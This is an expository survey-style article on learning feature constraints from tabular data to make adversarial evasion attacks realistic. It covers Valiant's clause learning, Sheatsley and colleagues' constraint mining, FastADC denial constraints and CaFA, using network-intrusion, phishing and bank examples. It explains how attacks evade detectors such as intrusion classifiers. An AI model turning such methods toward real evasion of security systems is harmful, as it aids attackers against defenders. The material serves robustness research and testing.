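# Learning feature constraints and data manifolds from tabular data for adversarial attacks

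## Adversarial examples in tables and the rules they break

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Researchers construct such inputs to measure a model's robustness, meaning how well its predictions hold up under deliberate attack. Much of the early research dealt with images, where nearly any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. Banks, hospitals and network operators also run models on tables, where a small change can produce an impossible record, such as one with 0.5 in a yes-or-no field. A model's error on such a record reveals little about its exposure to a real attacker. To test the model properly, an analyst needs a description of which records are possible. Often nobody has written one, and since about 2020 several research groups have tried to learn it from data.

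### Tabular classifiers and evasion

A tabular classifier reads one row of a table, a list of feature values describing one thing, and returns a label. In a network-flow table, each row summarises one exchange between two computers, with columns for the protocol, the service, the number of packets and the number of bytes. An intrusion detector labels the row benign or malicious. Ensembles of decision trees such as XGBoost and CatBoost have long been the standard choice, with neural networks as the main rival. Tabular foundation models are a newer alternative, trained once on a very large number of tables. They label new rows after reading some labelled ones, with no further training. In *TabFM*, Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues (2026) ranked their own model first among ready-to-use foundation models on the 51 datasets of the TabArena benchmark, and ahead of tuned systems that combine many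 conventional models. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared 11 models on 142 datasets and found the older methods ahead on tables of more than 100,000 rows and on tasks where the test rows come from people or places absent from the training data.

In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the trained model alone and changes the row it receives at prediction time. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) did this systematically by following the gradient, the direction in which changing the feature values changes the model's output fastest. Decision trees have no useful gradient, but an attacker can train a differentiable substitute and attack that instead (Biggio and Roli, 2017, *Wild Patterns*). *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani and colleagues, 2025) found poor robustness in TabPFNv2 and TabICL, two of the best-known tabular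 foundation models.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, used the substitute method to attack TabICL, XGBoost and a later version of TabPFN on network flows. In most settings, their altered flows changed more predictions than random noise of the same size. They let the attack change every feature and imposed no rules linking features, so they present the result as a weakness of the models in feature space and do not claim that anyone could send the altered traffic.

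### Structure constraints and relation constraints

An adversarial example can break a rule that involves only two columns. *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021) describes a network table in which the protocol is TCP or UDP and the service is SSH (remote login), DNS (looking up addresses) or NTP (setting clocks). SSH runs only over TCP, NTP only over UDP, and DNS over either, so only four of the six combinations can occur.

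Most models need numeric inputs, so engineers use one-hot encoding, which replaces each category column with one column per category and puts a 1 under the category that applies and a 0 under the others. For example, an SSH flow over TCP becomes (1, 0) for the protocol and (1, 0, 0) for the service. If an attack shifts each protocol value by 0.1, the protocol becomes (0.9, 0.1), which is invalid because a flow can't be part TCP and part UDP. Rounding restores a valid encoding but undoes the attack. If the attack shifts the protocol further, to (0.4, 0.6), rounding gives (0, 1), and the row describes an SSH session over UDP, which is impossible even though every column holds a legal value.

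The value 0.9 breaks a structure constraint, which is a limit on one feature or its encoding, such as an integer type, a range or a valid category. SSH over UDP breaks a relation constraint, which is a limit on how the values of several features may combine. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each from a table for detecting phishing pages. The altered row has 0.5 in a yes-or-no column for whether a page uses the mailto function. The same row has 100% empty links and 20% links to other sites, which no real page can have together. In network data, the number of packets limits the number of bytes (*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, 2026). In finance, *FraudBench* (2026) lists transaction amounts that must stay positive and loan fields that must agree arithmetically.

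Attacks designed for images can break even the simple limits. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran one such attack, HopSkipJump, on 1,000 network flows. It produced values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1.

### Feature space and problem space

The feature space is the set of rows a model could read, and the problem space is the set of objects those rows describe, such as network flows, web pages and loan files. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) links the two with a function φ that takes an object z and returns its row, x = φ(z). A program can easily compute a flow's row by counting its packets and filling in the columns, but finding a flow from a row is hard because many flows can share one row and some rows belong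 to no flow. An attacker who has computed a promising row must still find packets that produce it, and in many domains no formula does that. Changing the object also tends to change more features than the attacker intended. For example, padding a flow to raise its byte count may add packets and lengthen the session. The paper calls these by-products side-effect features.

They also set conditions for an attack on real objects. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the altered object must still do its job. For example, altered malware must still run. The object must also look genuine to a person who inspects it and survive any filtering before the row reaches the model.

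Some attacks manipulate objects directly and can meet all of these requirements, but someone has to design each one for its own domain. An attack on rows works for any table, but it has no way to turn a changed row back into a real object, so it relies on constraints instead. Constraints are an imperfect substitute, because a row can satisfy every rule of a network traffic table and still describe a flow that no longer carries out the intrusion.

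### The attack objective

Ben-Tov and colleagues state the task as a search. Given a classifier f, a row x with correct label y, a constraint set T and a budget B, find a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y,  x + d ⊨ T,  cost(d) ≤ B.

The first condition is that the model misclassifies the new row. The second is that the new row satisfies (⊨) every constraint in T. The third is that the change is small, but there is no single natural way to measure the size of a change in a table. Ben-Tov and colleagues use two measures: the number of features changed, and the largest change in any numerical feature after dividing by that feature's range, which puts bytes and seconds on a common scale. Neither measure accounts for what a change means. Switching a loan applicant from employed to unemployed changes only one feature, yet a lender might rightly reject the unemployed applicant, as Dyrmishi, Djilani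 and colleagues (2025) observe in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*.

Many attacks search with projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It starts at or near the original row and repeats one update:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ, y)) ).

L is the model's loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, and its gradient ∇L gives the direction to move each feature to increase the loss. The attack keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every feature by the same step size α. The projection Π then brings the row back within the budget, for example by clipping each feature to within a distance ε of its original value. The update does not use T. Repair, which changes a rule-breaking row until it complies, is a separate operation, although many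 papers also call it projection.

### Where the constraints come from

Analysts usually know the structure constraints, because the engineer who built the columns chose their types and encodings. Relation constraints are harder to find. Sheatsley and colleagues point out that a domain can contain several layers of abstraction, which makes its rules hard for experts to list by hand. A public dataset may also come without the packet captures a researcher would need to check a doubtful row. For *TabularBench*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) looked for public, real-world datasets for two-class problems whose feature relationships were documented or clear from the feature definitions, and found five. Writing down the rules takes much more work for some of these datasets than for others. The credit-scoring table has 28 features and 9 constraints, while the botnet table has 756 features and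 360 constraints. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) adopts the objective of Ben-Tov and colleagues and likewise mines its relation constraints from data, because they are difficult to specify.

The review by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers 53 studies, collected up to early March 2025, that propose attacks on tabular models. Of these, 44 address the feasibility of the altered rows in some way. Structure constraints appear in 38 studies and relation constraints in 28. Mutability is considered in 33, which leave unchanged any features an attacker cannot alter, such as a date of birth. Only 13 studies handle all three.

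Nineteen studies use explicit rules between features. In 14 of them, the researchers wrote the rules from domain knowledge. The other five extracted the rules automatically, with methods such as linear regression, correlation analysis and logical rule mining, and one of these five also used manual inspection. Thirteen studies, some of which also use explicit rules, enforce the relations between features implicitly, mostly through generative models.

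Learning T from data takes two main forms. The first produces rules that a person can read, such as "if the service is SSH, the protocol is TCP". Some algorithms start with every candidate rule and discard those that the data contradict, while others allow a small share of exceptions. The second estimates the data manifold, the thin region of feature space where real rows concentrate, and keeps the attack inside it. In the simplest version, the region consists of all rows with p(x) ≥ τ, where p is an estimated probability density and τ is a threshold. Generative models such as autoencoders do something similar less directly, by producing rows that resemble the training data.

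The two approaches differ on rare events. If DNS over TCP makes up one flow in 10,000, a single recorded case contradicts a strict rule against it, but a density threshold may still exclude it.

### Loose and strict constraint sets

The set of rows that T accepts only partly overlaps the set of rows that can exist, so T accepts some impossible rows and rejects some genuine ones.

The soundness of a rule set T is the degree to which the rows it accepts are possible, and a set with low soundness is too loose. Completeness is the degree to which T accepts the rows that are possible, and a set with low completeness is too strict. In the exact logical sense, T is sound if every x that satisfies it (x ⊨ T) can exist, and complete if every x that can exist satisfies it. Either property is trivial to obtain alone, since an empty rule set is complete because it accepts every row, and a set that rejects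 every row is sound.

For the six protocol and service pairs, the loose set below checks only that each column holds a valid category. The strict set accepts only pairs that occurred in a traffic log, so it rejects DNS over TCP, which happened not to appear in the log.

| Flow | Can it occur? | Loose set | Strict set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH over TCP | yes | accepts | accepts |
| SSH over UDP | no | accepts | rejects |
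| DNS over TCP | yes | accepts | rejects |
| DNS over UDP | yes | accepts | accepts |
| NTP over TCP | no | accepts | rejects |
| NTP over UDP | yes | accepts | accepts |

If all pairs carry equal weight, the loose set has completeness 4/4 and soundness 4/6, while the strict set has completeness 3/4 and soundness 3/3. A learned set can also be both unsound and incomplete, by accepting SSH over UDP and rejecting DNS over TCP.

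An evaluation with loose limits tends to overstate a model's vulnerability, because it counts errors on rows that no attacker could produce. Strict limits tend to understate it. For example, if an attacker could evade detection by moving a malicious DNS exchange from UDP to TCP, an evaluation with strict limits would record that evasion as a failed attack.

The experiment by Silva and colleagues shows how large the first error can be. Against a CatBoost intrusion detector with 99.3% accuracy on the unaltered flows, unconstrained HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the predictions. When the researchers rounded integers and kept one active category per feature, the figure fell to 42.9%. That figure may be too high, because the check covered only structure constraints and some of the remaining rows may pair a protocol with a connection state that it cannot have. It could also be too low, because the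 tool applied the limits after the attack had finished, and an attack that accounts for them from the start might do better. A2PM, a method designed for tables, changed 89.2% of the predictions on the same flows.

Sheatsley and colleagues found that up to 82% of the adversarial rows from standard attacks broke the constraints they had learned, and that enforcing those constraints raised model accuracy under attack by up to 34%. They chose the most permissive constraints their method could learn. Still, both measurements rely on the learned constraints, and if these wrongly reject genuine rows, the model would look more robust than it is.

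Whether ignoring constraints overstates or understates robustness also depends on what happens to invalid rows. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that it overstates robustness. In the setting they describe, a monitoring system quarantines any input that breaks a rule, so an attack that ignores the rules wastes attempts on rows that the system rejects, and each of these counts as a failed attack. Silva and colleagues also found higher robustness against unconstrained attacks once they discounted unrealistic rows. The detector scored 83 out of 100 against these attacks and 65 against the constrained ones, a group that included A2PM. Against the most effective attack in each group, the scores were 73 and 13.

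## Learning logical rules by discarding those the data contradict

One way to learn explicit rules is to list every rule that a fixed template can express, discard those that real rows break, and keep the rest as the constraint set. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, proved that this procedure works for a broad family of logical formulas. In 2021, Sheatsley and colleagues adapted it to tables of network flows and phishing pages.

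### Valiant's algorithm

Valiant's version handles columns that are either true or false. Its rules are clauses, which are conditions joined by "or", such as "A is true or B is false". A row must meet at least one condition in every clause. Such a set of clauses is a formula in conjunctive normal form (CNF). Valiant limited each clause to a fixed maximum of w conditions, which keeps the number of candidate clauses manageable, at fewer than (2t)^(w+1) for t columns.

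The algorithm starts with every candidate clause, reads the rows one at a time, and deletes the clauses that each row violates. For two columns A and B, the candidates of width two are "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B". A row in which both columns are false deletes "A or B", and a row in which both are true deletes "not A or not B". The two remaining clauses require A and B to be equal.

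This procedure needs no examples of impossible rows, which ordinary datasets lack. It deletes a clause if any real row violates it and keeps the clause otherwise. The starting set contains contradictory clauses, so no row satisfies all of them, and each deletion can only increase the number of accepted rows. The procedure never deletes a true clause, because every real row satisfies it. If clauses on the list can express the true limits, the accepted region therefore never grows beyond those limits.

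Some families of rules cannot be learned from possible rows alone. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026) describes the known condition for learning this way. Each rule set accepts some set of rows, and the family of accepted sets must stay simple even after adding all their intersections. Clauses of bounded width meet the condition because combining two sets of such clauses gives another set of the same kind. A family in which any single row might be the one impossible row fails because its intersections include every set of rows.

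Valiant also bounded the number of rows needed. If the current clauses still reject at least a fraction 1/h of real rows, weighted by how often each occurs, each new row has at least a 1/h chance of deleting a clause. With S candidate clauses, at most S deletions are possible, and 2h(S + ln h) rows bring the rejected fraction below 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h. For 10 columns and width two, S is at most 8,000, so the bound is about 1.6 million rows for an error of 1%. Because the error is a share of all traffic, a rule set can keep it below 1% and still reject every flow of a rare type.

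Some rule sets need far fewer rows. *Learning CNF formulas from uniform random solutions in the local lemma regime* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies rows drawn uniformly from all those that satisfy the rules. If each column appears in few enough clauses and any two clauses share few columns, the algorithm recovers the exact rules from a number of rows that grows only logarithmically with the number of columns. If clauses may share nearly all their columns, exact recovery can take exponentially many rows, whatever the method. *Learning CNF Formulas from Uniform Random Solutions* (Feng, Yu and Zhang, 2026) shows that tolerating a small error ε removes the need for exponentially many rows. If each column appears in even fewer clauses, Valiant's algorithm needs roughly n/ε rows for n columns, and no method can do much better. Real tables are far from uniform. A traffic log, for example,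 repeats common flows many times and may hold only one or two examples of a rare one.

### Clauses for categories and measurements

Sheatsley and colleagues replaced the true-or-false conditions with membership in a set, such as "the service is DNS or NTP". For each column, they listed the sets of observed values, leaving out the empty set, which no row could match, and the full set, which every row would match. A clause joins one condition from every column with "or". A column with n values has 2ⁿ − 2 usable sets, and the number of candidate clauses is the product of these counts across the columns.

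Unlike Valiant's short clauses, these always involve every column, so a rule about two columns takes several clauses in a wider table. Suppose a third column records whether a flow was short or long. The rule "SSH needs TCP" then becomes two clauses, one ending in "or the flow is short" and the other in "or the flow is long". No flow is both short and long, so a row can satisfy both clauses only by obeying the rule.

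Measurements such as packet rates have too many distinct values to list. Sheatsley and colleagues group them into bins with OPTICS (Ordering Points to Identify the Clustering Structure), an algorithm that finds clusters of nearby values. They chose it partly because it does not require the analyst to set the number of clusters. Setting that number would mean guessing part of the constraints in advance. The learner treats each bin as a category, so a condition can be "between 0.25 and 0.50, or between 0.75 and 1.00".

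The method can also learn rules from gaps between clusters of values. Internet packets, for instance, tend to be either small or large, so the method can infer from the gap that no packet has a size in between. This inference may be wrong, since a gap can also appear because the table has too few rows.

Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that binning hides any relation between values within the same bins. For example, a web address cannot contain more digits than characters. But if one bin covers lengths from 40 to 80 and another covers digit counts from 30 to 60, the learned clauses cannot distinguish a valid address of 70 characters with 35 digits from an impossible one of 45 characters with 55 digits. In their version of the method, Ben-Tov and colleagues replaced OPTICS with k-means, which requires a preset number of bins, and got better results with four or six bins per column.

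### The protocol and service example

In the network example, the protocol column has two usable sets, {TCP} and {UDP}, and the service column has six, which gives 12 candidate clauses. Suppose the data contain all four possible flows: SSH over TCP, DNS over TCP, DNS over UDP and NTP over UDP. Each clause forbids the flows that fail both of its conditions, and the algorithm deletes the clause if any of those flows appears in the data. The last column of the table shows what happens if DNS over UDP is missing.

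| Clause | Flows it forbids | All four rows | DNS over UDP missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCP, or SSH | UDP-DNS, UDP-NTP | deleted | deleted |
| TCP, or DNS | UDP-SSH, UDP-NTP | deleted | deleted |
| TCP, or NTP | UDP-SSH, UDP-DNS | deleted | kept |
| TCP, or SSH/DNS | UDP-NTP | deleted | deleted |
| TCP, or SSH/NTP | UDP-DNS | deleted | kept |
| TCP, or DNS/NTP | UDP-SSH | kept | kept |
| UDP, or SSH | TCP-DNS, TCP-NTP | deleted | deleted |
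| UDP, or DNS | TCP-SSH, TCP-NTP | deleted | deleted |
| UDP, or NTP | TCP-SSH, TCP-DNS | deleted | deleted |
| UDP, or SSH/DNS | TCP-NTP | kept | kept |
| UDP, or SSH/NTP | TCP-DNS | deleted | deleted |
| UDP, or DNS/NTP | TCP-SSH | deleted | deleted |

Two clauses remain after all four rows. One forbids SSH over UDP and the other forbids NTP over TCP, and together they form the true rule.

If each condition may name only a single value, six of the 12 clauses remain, and the four rows contradict all six. The learned set is therefore empty and accepts SSH over UDP. The true rule needs a condition that names two services, which the restricted list doesn't have.

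If the DNS over UDP row is missing, four clauses survive. One of them, "TCP, or NTP", wrongly forbids DNS over UDP. The restricted list also contains this clause, because each of its conditions names a single value. The rules learned from that list now also reject SSH over UDP, correctly but only because the row is missing.

The clause "TCP, or NTP" already forbids everything that two of the other surviving clauses forbid, so those two are redundant, but the algorithm keeps them. Finding the smallest equivalent set is much harder. *Making Logic a First-Class Citizen in Generative ML for Networking* (2025), a paper on learning rules from network data, describes this search as NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

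### How the size of the value sets controls strictness

Sheatsley and colleagues write k for the number of values in each condition, whereas Valiant used it for the width of a clause. They illustrate the effect of k with two columns, one with values A to D and the other with values 1 to 4. Of the 16 possible combinations, the data contain four: (A, 4), (B, 4), (C, 4) and (D, 1).

| k | Candidate clauses | Surviving clauses | Combinations accepted |
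|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 4 |

At k = 1 the only rule left is "D, or 4". It accepts the four observed rows and three new ones, (D, 2), (D, 3) and (D, 4). At k = 2 the rules accept only one new row, (D, 4), and at k = 3 they accept none.

The memorisation at k = 3 follows from the form of the clauses. A set of three values out of four omits one, so a clause built from such sets forbids exactly one row, the one with the omitted value in every column. Learning deletes the clauses that forbid observed rows and keeps those that forbid all other rows. The same happens in any table when k is one less than the number of values. An attacker limited by these rules could only submit copies of rows already in the data, and would succeed only if the model already misclassified one of them.

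The paper also proves that raising k never admits a row that was rejected at a smaller k. If a surviving clause rejects a row, each of its conditions can be given one more value, other than the row's own value in that column, and the new clause will still reject the row. Every observed row that satisfied the old clause also satisfies the new one, so the new clause survives too. The proof assumes that all columns have the same number of values and that k stays below that number.

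In the protocol and service example, the method recovered the true rule by memorising the observed flows. There are two protocols and three services, so each clause that names two services forbids exactly one flow. Accepting only the observed flows was correct because the data contained every flow that can occur. In a larger table, clauses of this kind can describe any set of rows, and Hanneke and colleagues prove that no manageable number of examples is enough in that case.

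Sheatsley and colleagues chose k = 1 for their experiments to model what they call the worst-case adversary, the attacker with the fewest restrictions, because a model that withstands this attacker should also withstand more restricted ones. Among the rule sets their proof compares, k = 1 accepts the most rows. However, a real attacker may be able to use rows that the k = 1 rules reject, as the missing DNS row shows.

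Setting k = 1 is also less permissive than it looks when columns have few values. For a column with two values, it is already the strictest choice, because naming one value leaves out only one. In a table where every column has two values, the k = 1 rules accept only the training rows. This matters for NSL-KDD, the network-intrusion dataset in the study, because at least seven of its 11 columns must have had only two values after binning. The columns gave about 10,000 candidate clauses at k = 1, one for each combination of values, and 11 columns with two values each would already give 2,048.

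### Whether the learned rules are always sound

Sheatsley and colleagues write that the learned rules "will always be sound", meaning that they never accept an impossible row. They argue that the initial list contains every true constraint and that real rows never remove one, so any row that passes the final set satisfies all the true constraints. By the same argument, the set can be incomplete, because a false constraint stays until a row contradicts it.

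This reasoning requires the full list of candidates, with value sets of every size. Setting k = 1 removes most of them, and a true rule that is not a candidate cannot be learned. Valiant's theorem has the same limit, since it guarantees no false acceptances only when the true formula belongs to the family being learned. The paper acknowledges that lowering k trades some soundness for generalisation, so "always" does not apply to the rules used in its experiments. Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured a soundness of 7.9% for k = 1 rules on a table of bank customers.

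With the full list, the guarantee holds but has little practical value, because the list includes clauses that each forbid a single row, so the learned set accepts only combinations already in the data. Soundness also applies only to the binned values, and an impossible pair of measurements can fall into the same bins as a possible one.

The k = 1 rules can therefore accept invalid inputs or reject valid ones, so the accuracy under attack measured with them may be higher or lower than the model's true accuracy under attack.

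### Clause counts and mining cost

Before mining, Sheatsley and colleagues reduced NSL-KDD from 41 features to 11, which lowered their models' accuracy from 77% to 70%. They reduced the phishing dataset from 48 features to 10 with no loss of accuracy, which stayed above 94%. Mining the full datasets at k = 1 then left 5,330 clauses for NSL-KDD, about half of the candidates, and 1,995 for phishing, about a quarter.

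Both sets were still shrinking as rows were added. With only the training rows, the method had kept 5,874 and 2,143 clauses. The additional rows evidently contradicted several hundred of these, and more data would probably remove others. A large clause count therefore doesn't show that the domain is well understood, since a smaller sample rules out fewer clauses.

The algorithm checks each row against each remaining clause, so its running time is at most proportional to the number of rows times the number of candidates. At k = 1, the number of candidates is found by multiplying together the number of values in each column. Sheatsley and colleagues timed the algorithm on three datasets and estimated its running time on two more, DREBIN (Android apps) and a9a (census records).

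| Dataset | Rows | Candidate clauses | Mining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 10,000 | 8,400 | 7 seconds |
| NSL-KDD | 150,000 | 10,000 | 3 minutes |
| CICDDoS2019 | 2.5 million | 13,000 | 76 minutes |
| DREBIN | 120,000 | 560,000 | 2.2 hours (estimate) |
| a9a | 46,000 | 7.6 million | 11 hours (estimate) |

These times leave out the binning, which took much longer. As configured, OPTICS compares every pair of values, so its running time grows with the square of the number of rows. The whole process took just over three days for NSL-KDD and about a day for phishing. Sampling could shorten this considerably. With 1% of the NSL-KDD training rows, OPTICS consistently found 16 of the 18 clusters it found with all the rows.

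The number of features is a harder limit. Every extra two-valued feature doubles the number of candidates, so the running time grows exponentially with the number of features but only linearly with the number of rows. Even with two values per feature, the 756-feature botnet table that Simonetto and colleagues used would produce more than 10²²⁷ candidates. Mining such a table requires discarding nearly all its features and losing any rules that involve them.

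Larger value sets increase the number of candidate clauses further. Eleven columns with four values each give about 4 million clauses at k = 1 and about 4 trillion with sets of every size. Ben-Tov and colleagues call settings other than k = 1 intractable in practice, and even at k = 1 their version kept 51,000 clauses for the 11-feature bank table. The exception is the memorising setting, where each set omits one of its column's values. A column has as many of these sets as it has single values, so the strictest rules require no more candidates than the loosest, but they amount to a list of the training rows.

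### The network rules it recovered

Thousands of clauses that each span 11 columns are hard to read one by one. Sheatsley and colleagues tested whether the NSL-KDD rules reflected real limits by constructing inputs around rules they expected to find and checking them against the learned set. The set had captured a TCP rule that if a connection ends with the REJ flag, which marks a refused attempt, the number of bytes sent must be zero. This holds because the dataset counts bytes only after the two computers finish their opening exchange. The set also reflected a rule known to network experts, that a packet whose source and destination have the same address and port never receives a response.

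In another recovered pattern, flows with errors in the opening exchange towards a particular service were spread across many destination computers. Nearly all of these flows came from probes, in which an attacker contacts many machines to find out which services they run. The pattern describes how the recorded attackers behaved, but the protocol also allows an attacker to probe a single machine. The algorithm cannot distinguish such habits from real limits because it keeps any pattern that the data never contradict. The checks confirm that the method can find genuine rules, but they cover only a few of the 5,330 clauses, and the researchers selected those few by looking for rules they already knew.

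A single wrong row can also remove a genuine rule. If a logging error records one SSH flow over UDP, the algorithm deletes the clause forbidding it, however many correct rows satisfy it. Sheatsley and colleagues therefore assume the data has no noise. Similarly, if a service stops supporting a protocol, old rows have already deleted the clause that would express the new limit. The researchers suggest recording which clauses each row removes, so that an analyst who identifies an outdated row can restore any clause that no other row contradicts. The same record would help with logging errors, but only once someone had found the faulty row.

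## Mining denial constraints that tolerate exceptions

Database researchers also learn rules from records that contain errors. Unlike Valiant's algorithm, some of their methods keep a rule if its exceptions are rare enough. Ben-Tov and colleagues used one of these methods, FastADC, to learn constraints for their attack system, CaFA. FastADC finds denial constraints, which are rules about pairs of rows.

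### Rules about pairs of rows

A denial constraint names a combination of comparisons that must not hold together for any two rows t and s:

∀ t, s: ¬(p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₘ).

The symbol ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Each p is a predicate, which compares two values with one of the operators =, ≠, <, ≤, > and ≥. For example, t.age < s.age holds if the first person is younger than the second. A pair of rows violates the constraint if it satisfies every predicate.

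Several familiar database rules have this form. A key is a set of columns whose values identify a row, and a functional dependency is a rule that the value in one column determines the value in another. Chu, Ilyas and Papotti (2013), in *Discovering Denial Constraints*, give these examples from US tax records:

| Rule | Type | Denied combination |
|---|---|---|
| Area code and phone number identify a person | key | same area code, same phone number |
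| Zip code determines state | functional dependency | same zip code, different state |
| Anyone who lives in Denver lives in Colorado | conditional functional dependency | city is Denver, state is not Colorado |
| A person's single-tax exemption cannot exceed their salary | single-row rule | salary lower than exemption |
| Within a state, a lower salary never has a higher tax rate | order rule | same state, lower salary, higher tax rate |

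The Denver rule compares a value with a constant, and the exemption rule compares two columns of the same row. Many mining algorithms, including FastADC, leave out constants and only compare two different rows.

### Measuring exceptions

A hard rule allows no violations, while a soft rule allows them up to a chosen threshold ε. *Approximate Denial Constraints* (Livshits, Heidari and colleagues, 2020) examines three ways to measure violations. In its example table of 15 tax records, which make 210 ordered pairs, two pairs of people break the rule that a higher income in the same state means higher tax. The rule that zip code determines state fails because one Illinois resident has a Washington zip code and so conflicts with eight other people.

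| Measure | Income and tax | Zip code and state |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ordered pairs that violate the rule | 2/210 = 0.95% | 16/210 = 7.6% |
| Share of rows involved in a violation | 4/15 = 27% | 9/15 = 60% |
| Smallest share of rows whose removal ends all violations | 2/15 = 13% | 1/15 = 6.7% |

The income rule passes a 5% threshold on pairs but fails one on rows. The removal measure best reflects the single faulty record behind the zip code violations, but computing it exactly for denial constraints is NP-hard.

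A hard rule fails at the first conflicting pair, but when violations are measured as a share of all pairs, one malformed row in a large table has little effect. Each row in a table of n rows belongs to 2(n − 1) of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs, a share of 2/n. CaFA's training set for the bank-marketing data has about 39,000 rows, so one malformed row can add at most 0.005 percentage points to a rule's violation rate. It would take nearly 200 rows, each in conflict with every other row, to push a rule with no other violations past a threshold of 1%.

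### How FastADC finds the rules

Chu and colleagues introduced FASTDC, whose two-stage method most later algorithms follow. It first records which predicates each pair of rows satisfies, then searches the results for rules. Comparing all the pairs is slow, and FASTDC took about 20 hours on 20 machines to process one million tax records. Livshits and colleagues reduced the running time by mining a sample of the rows. With 30% to 40% of the rows, their algorithm found nearly the same rules in as little as a tenth of the time.

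Xiao, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Approximate Denial Constraint Discovery*, sped up both stages with FastADC, which was on average 7.5 times faster than the algorithm of Livshits and colleagues. At a threshold of 1%, it found 13,484 rules in 500,000 tax records in about 20 minutes on one four-core machine. Pena, Porto and Naumann (2022), in *Fast Algorithms for Denial Constraint Discovery*, reported speed-ups of up to ten times over earlier methods.

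FastADC begins by listing the predicates. Predicates on numerical columns can use all six comparison operators, while those on categorical columns can use only = and ≠. A predicate can also compare two different columns if they have the same type and share at least 30% of their values.

FastADC then builds the evidence for each ordered pair of rows, which is the set of predicates that the pair satisfies. Many pairs have identical evidence, so it stores each distinct set once, with a count. To save time, it first encodes the evidence in a shorter form, with one bit for a category comparison (same or different) and two bits for a numerical one (less, equal or greater). It starts by assuming that all categories differ and that the first row's number is always smaller. It then uses an index of the rows by value to find the pairs for which this is wrong, and corrects only those. In the worst case,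 the work still grows with the square of the number of rows.

The algorithm starts from an empty rule, which every pair violates, and goes through the evidence sets from most to least common. For each set, it tries both accepting the pairs with that set as exceptions and adding a predicate that they do not satisfy, so that they no longer violate the rule. It abandons an option once its exceptions are certain to exceed the threshold. It keeps only minimal rules, meaning those whose exceptions would exceed the threshold if any predicate were removed.

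### A worked example on bank clients

The bank-marketing data records how many times the bank contacted each client before the current campaign, and the outcome of the previous campaign. The following made-up table has six clients.

| Client | Previous contacts | Previous outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | unknown |
| 2 | 0 | unknown |
| 3 | 0 | unknown |
| 4 | 1 | failure |
| 5 | 1 | success |
| 6 | 2 | failure |

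If both columns use only = and ≠, the 30 ordered pairs produce four evidence sets:

| Contacts | Outcome | Ordered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| different | different | 20 |
| same | same | 6 |
| same | different | 2 |
| different | same | 2 |

Suppose the threshold is 10%, which allows three exceptions. The 20 pairs that differ in both columns are too many to be exceptions, so the rule must include "same contacts" or "same outcome", neither of which they satisfy. The six pairs that agree in both columns are also too many, so the rule must include "different contacts" or "different outcome". Two useful combinations remain:

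- ¬(same contacts ∧ different outcome)
- ¬(same outcome ∧ different contacts)

Each rule has two violating pairs out of 30, or 6.7%. Clients 4 and 5 violate the first rule because the bank contacted both once, with different outcomes. Clients 4 and 6 violate the second.

With a threshold of zero, the search returns neither rule. With a threshold of 30%, it returns a shorter rule, that no two clients have the same number of previous contacts, because only eight of the 30 pairs violate it. The rule about contacts and outcomes is then no longer minimal, so the search drops it. A high threshold can therefore replace a useful rule with a worse one.

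### What the 1% threshold means

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe their 1% threshold once as a share of row pairs and once as a share of training rows. The threshold must apply to pairs, because Xiao and colleagues built FastADC to measure only the share of violating pairs.

The two readings can give very different results. If one faulty row conflicts with every other row, every row is involved in a violation, but in a large table only a tiny share of pairs violates the rule. Livshits and colleagues prove that if at most a share ε of rows is involved in violations, at most a share 2ε of pairs violates the rule.

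A threshold of 1% of pairs is generous, allowing about 15 million violations per rule in the bank training set. Chu and colleagues tested far lower thresholds, from one to nine millionths, on tables of 10,000 rows with 0.1% of the cells corrupted. As they raised the threshold, the algorithm at first recovered more of the rules that experts had written, then fewer. The decline came from overly short rules, as in the example of the bank clients. In hospital data, for instance, a correct rule is that rows with the same provider number have the same phone number. A high threshold shortens this to the false rule that no two rows have the same provider number.

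The same can happen with a 1% tolerance in any column with many distinct values. If a bank spreads its calls evenly over the year, only about 0.3% of pairs of calls share a date, so FastADC would accept the rule that no two calls share a date.

### From two rows to one

An attack changes one row at a time, so CaFA needs rules that it can check on a single row. It gets them by fixing the other row of each pair to a row from the training data. For the rule ¬(same contacts ∧ different outcome), fixing client 1 gives

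¬(x.contacts = 0 ∧ x.outcome ≠ unknown),

where x is the row under attack. In other words, if the bank has never contacted the client before, the previous outcome must be unknown. This is one of the golden constraints for the bank data, which are rules that people wrote and took as true, and every row in the dataset satisfies it.

The original two-row rule is false because clients with the same number of contacts can respond differently. It still gives a correct test if the fixed row is a client whom the bank never contacted. If the fixed row is client 4, the rule gives the false test that one previous contact implies failure, and this test would reject client 5.

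The other rule in the example, ¬(same outcome ∧ different contacts), behaves the same way. Fixing client 1 gives the test that an unknown outcome implies no previous contact, which is also a golden constraint. Fixing client 4 gives the false test that every failure followed exactly one contact.

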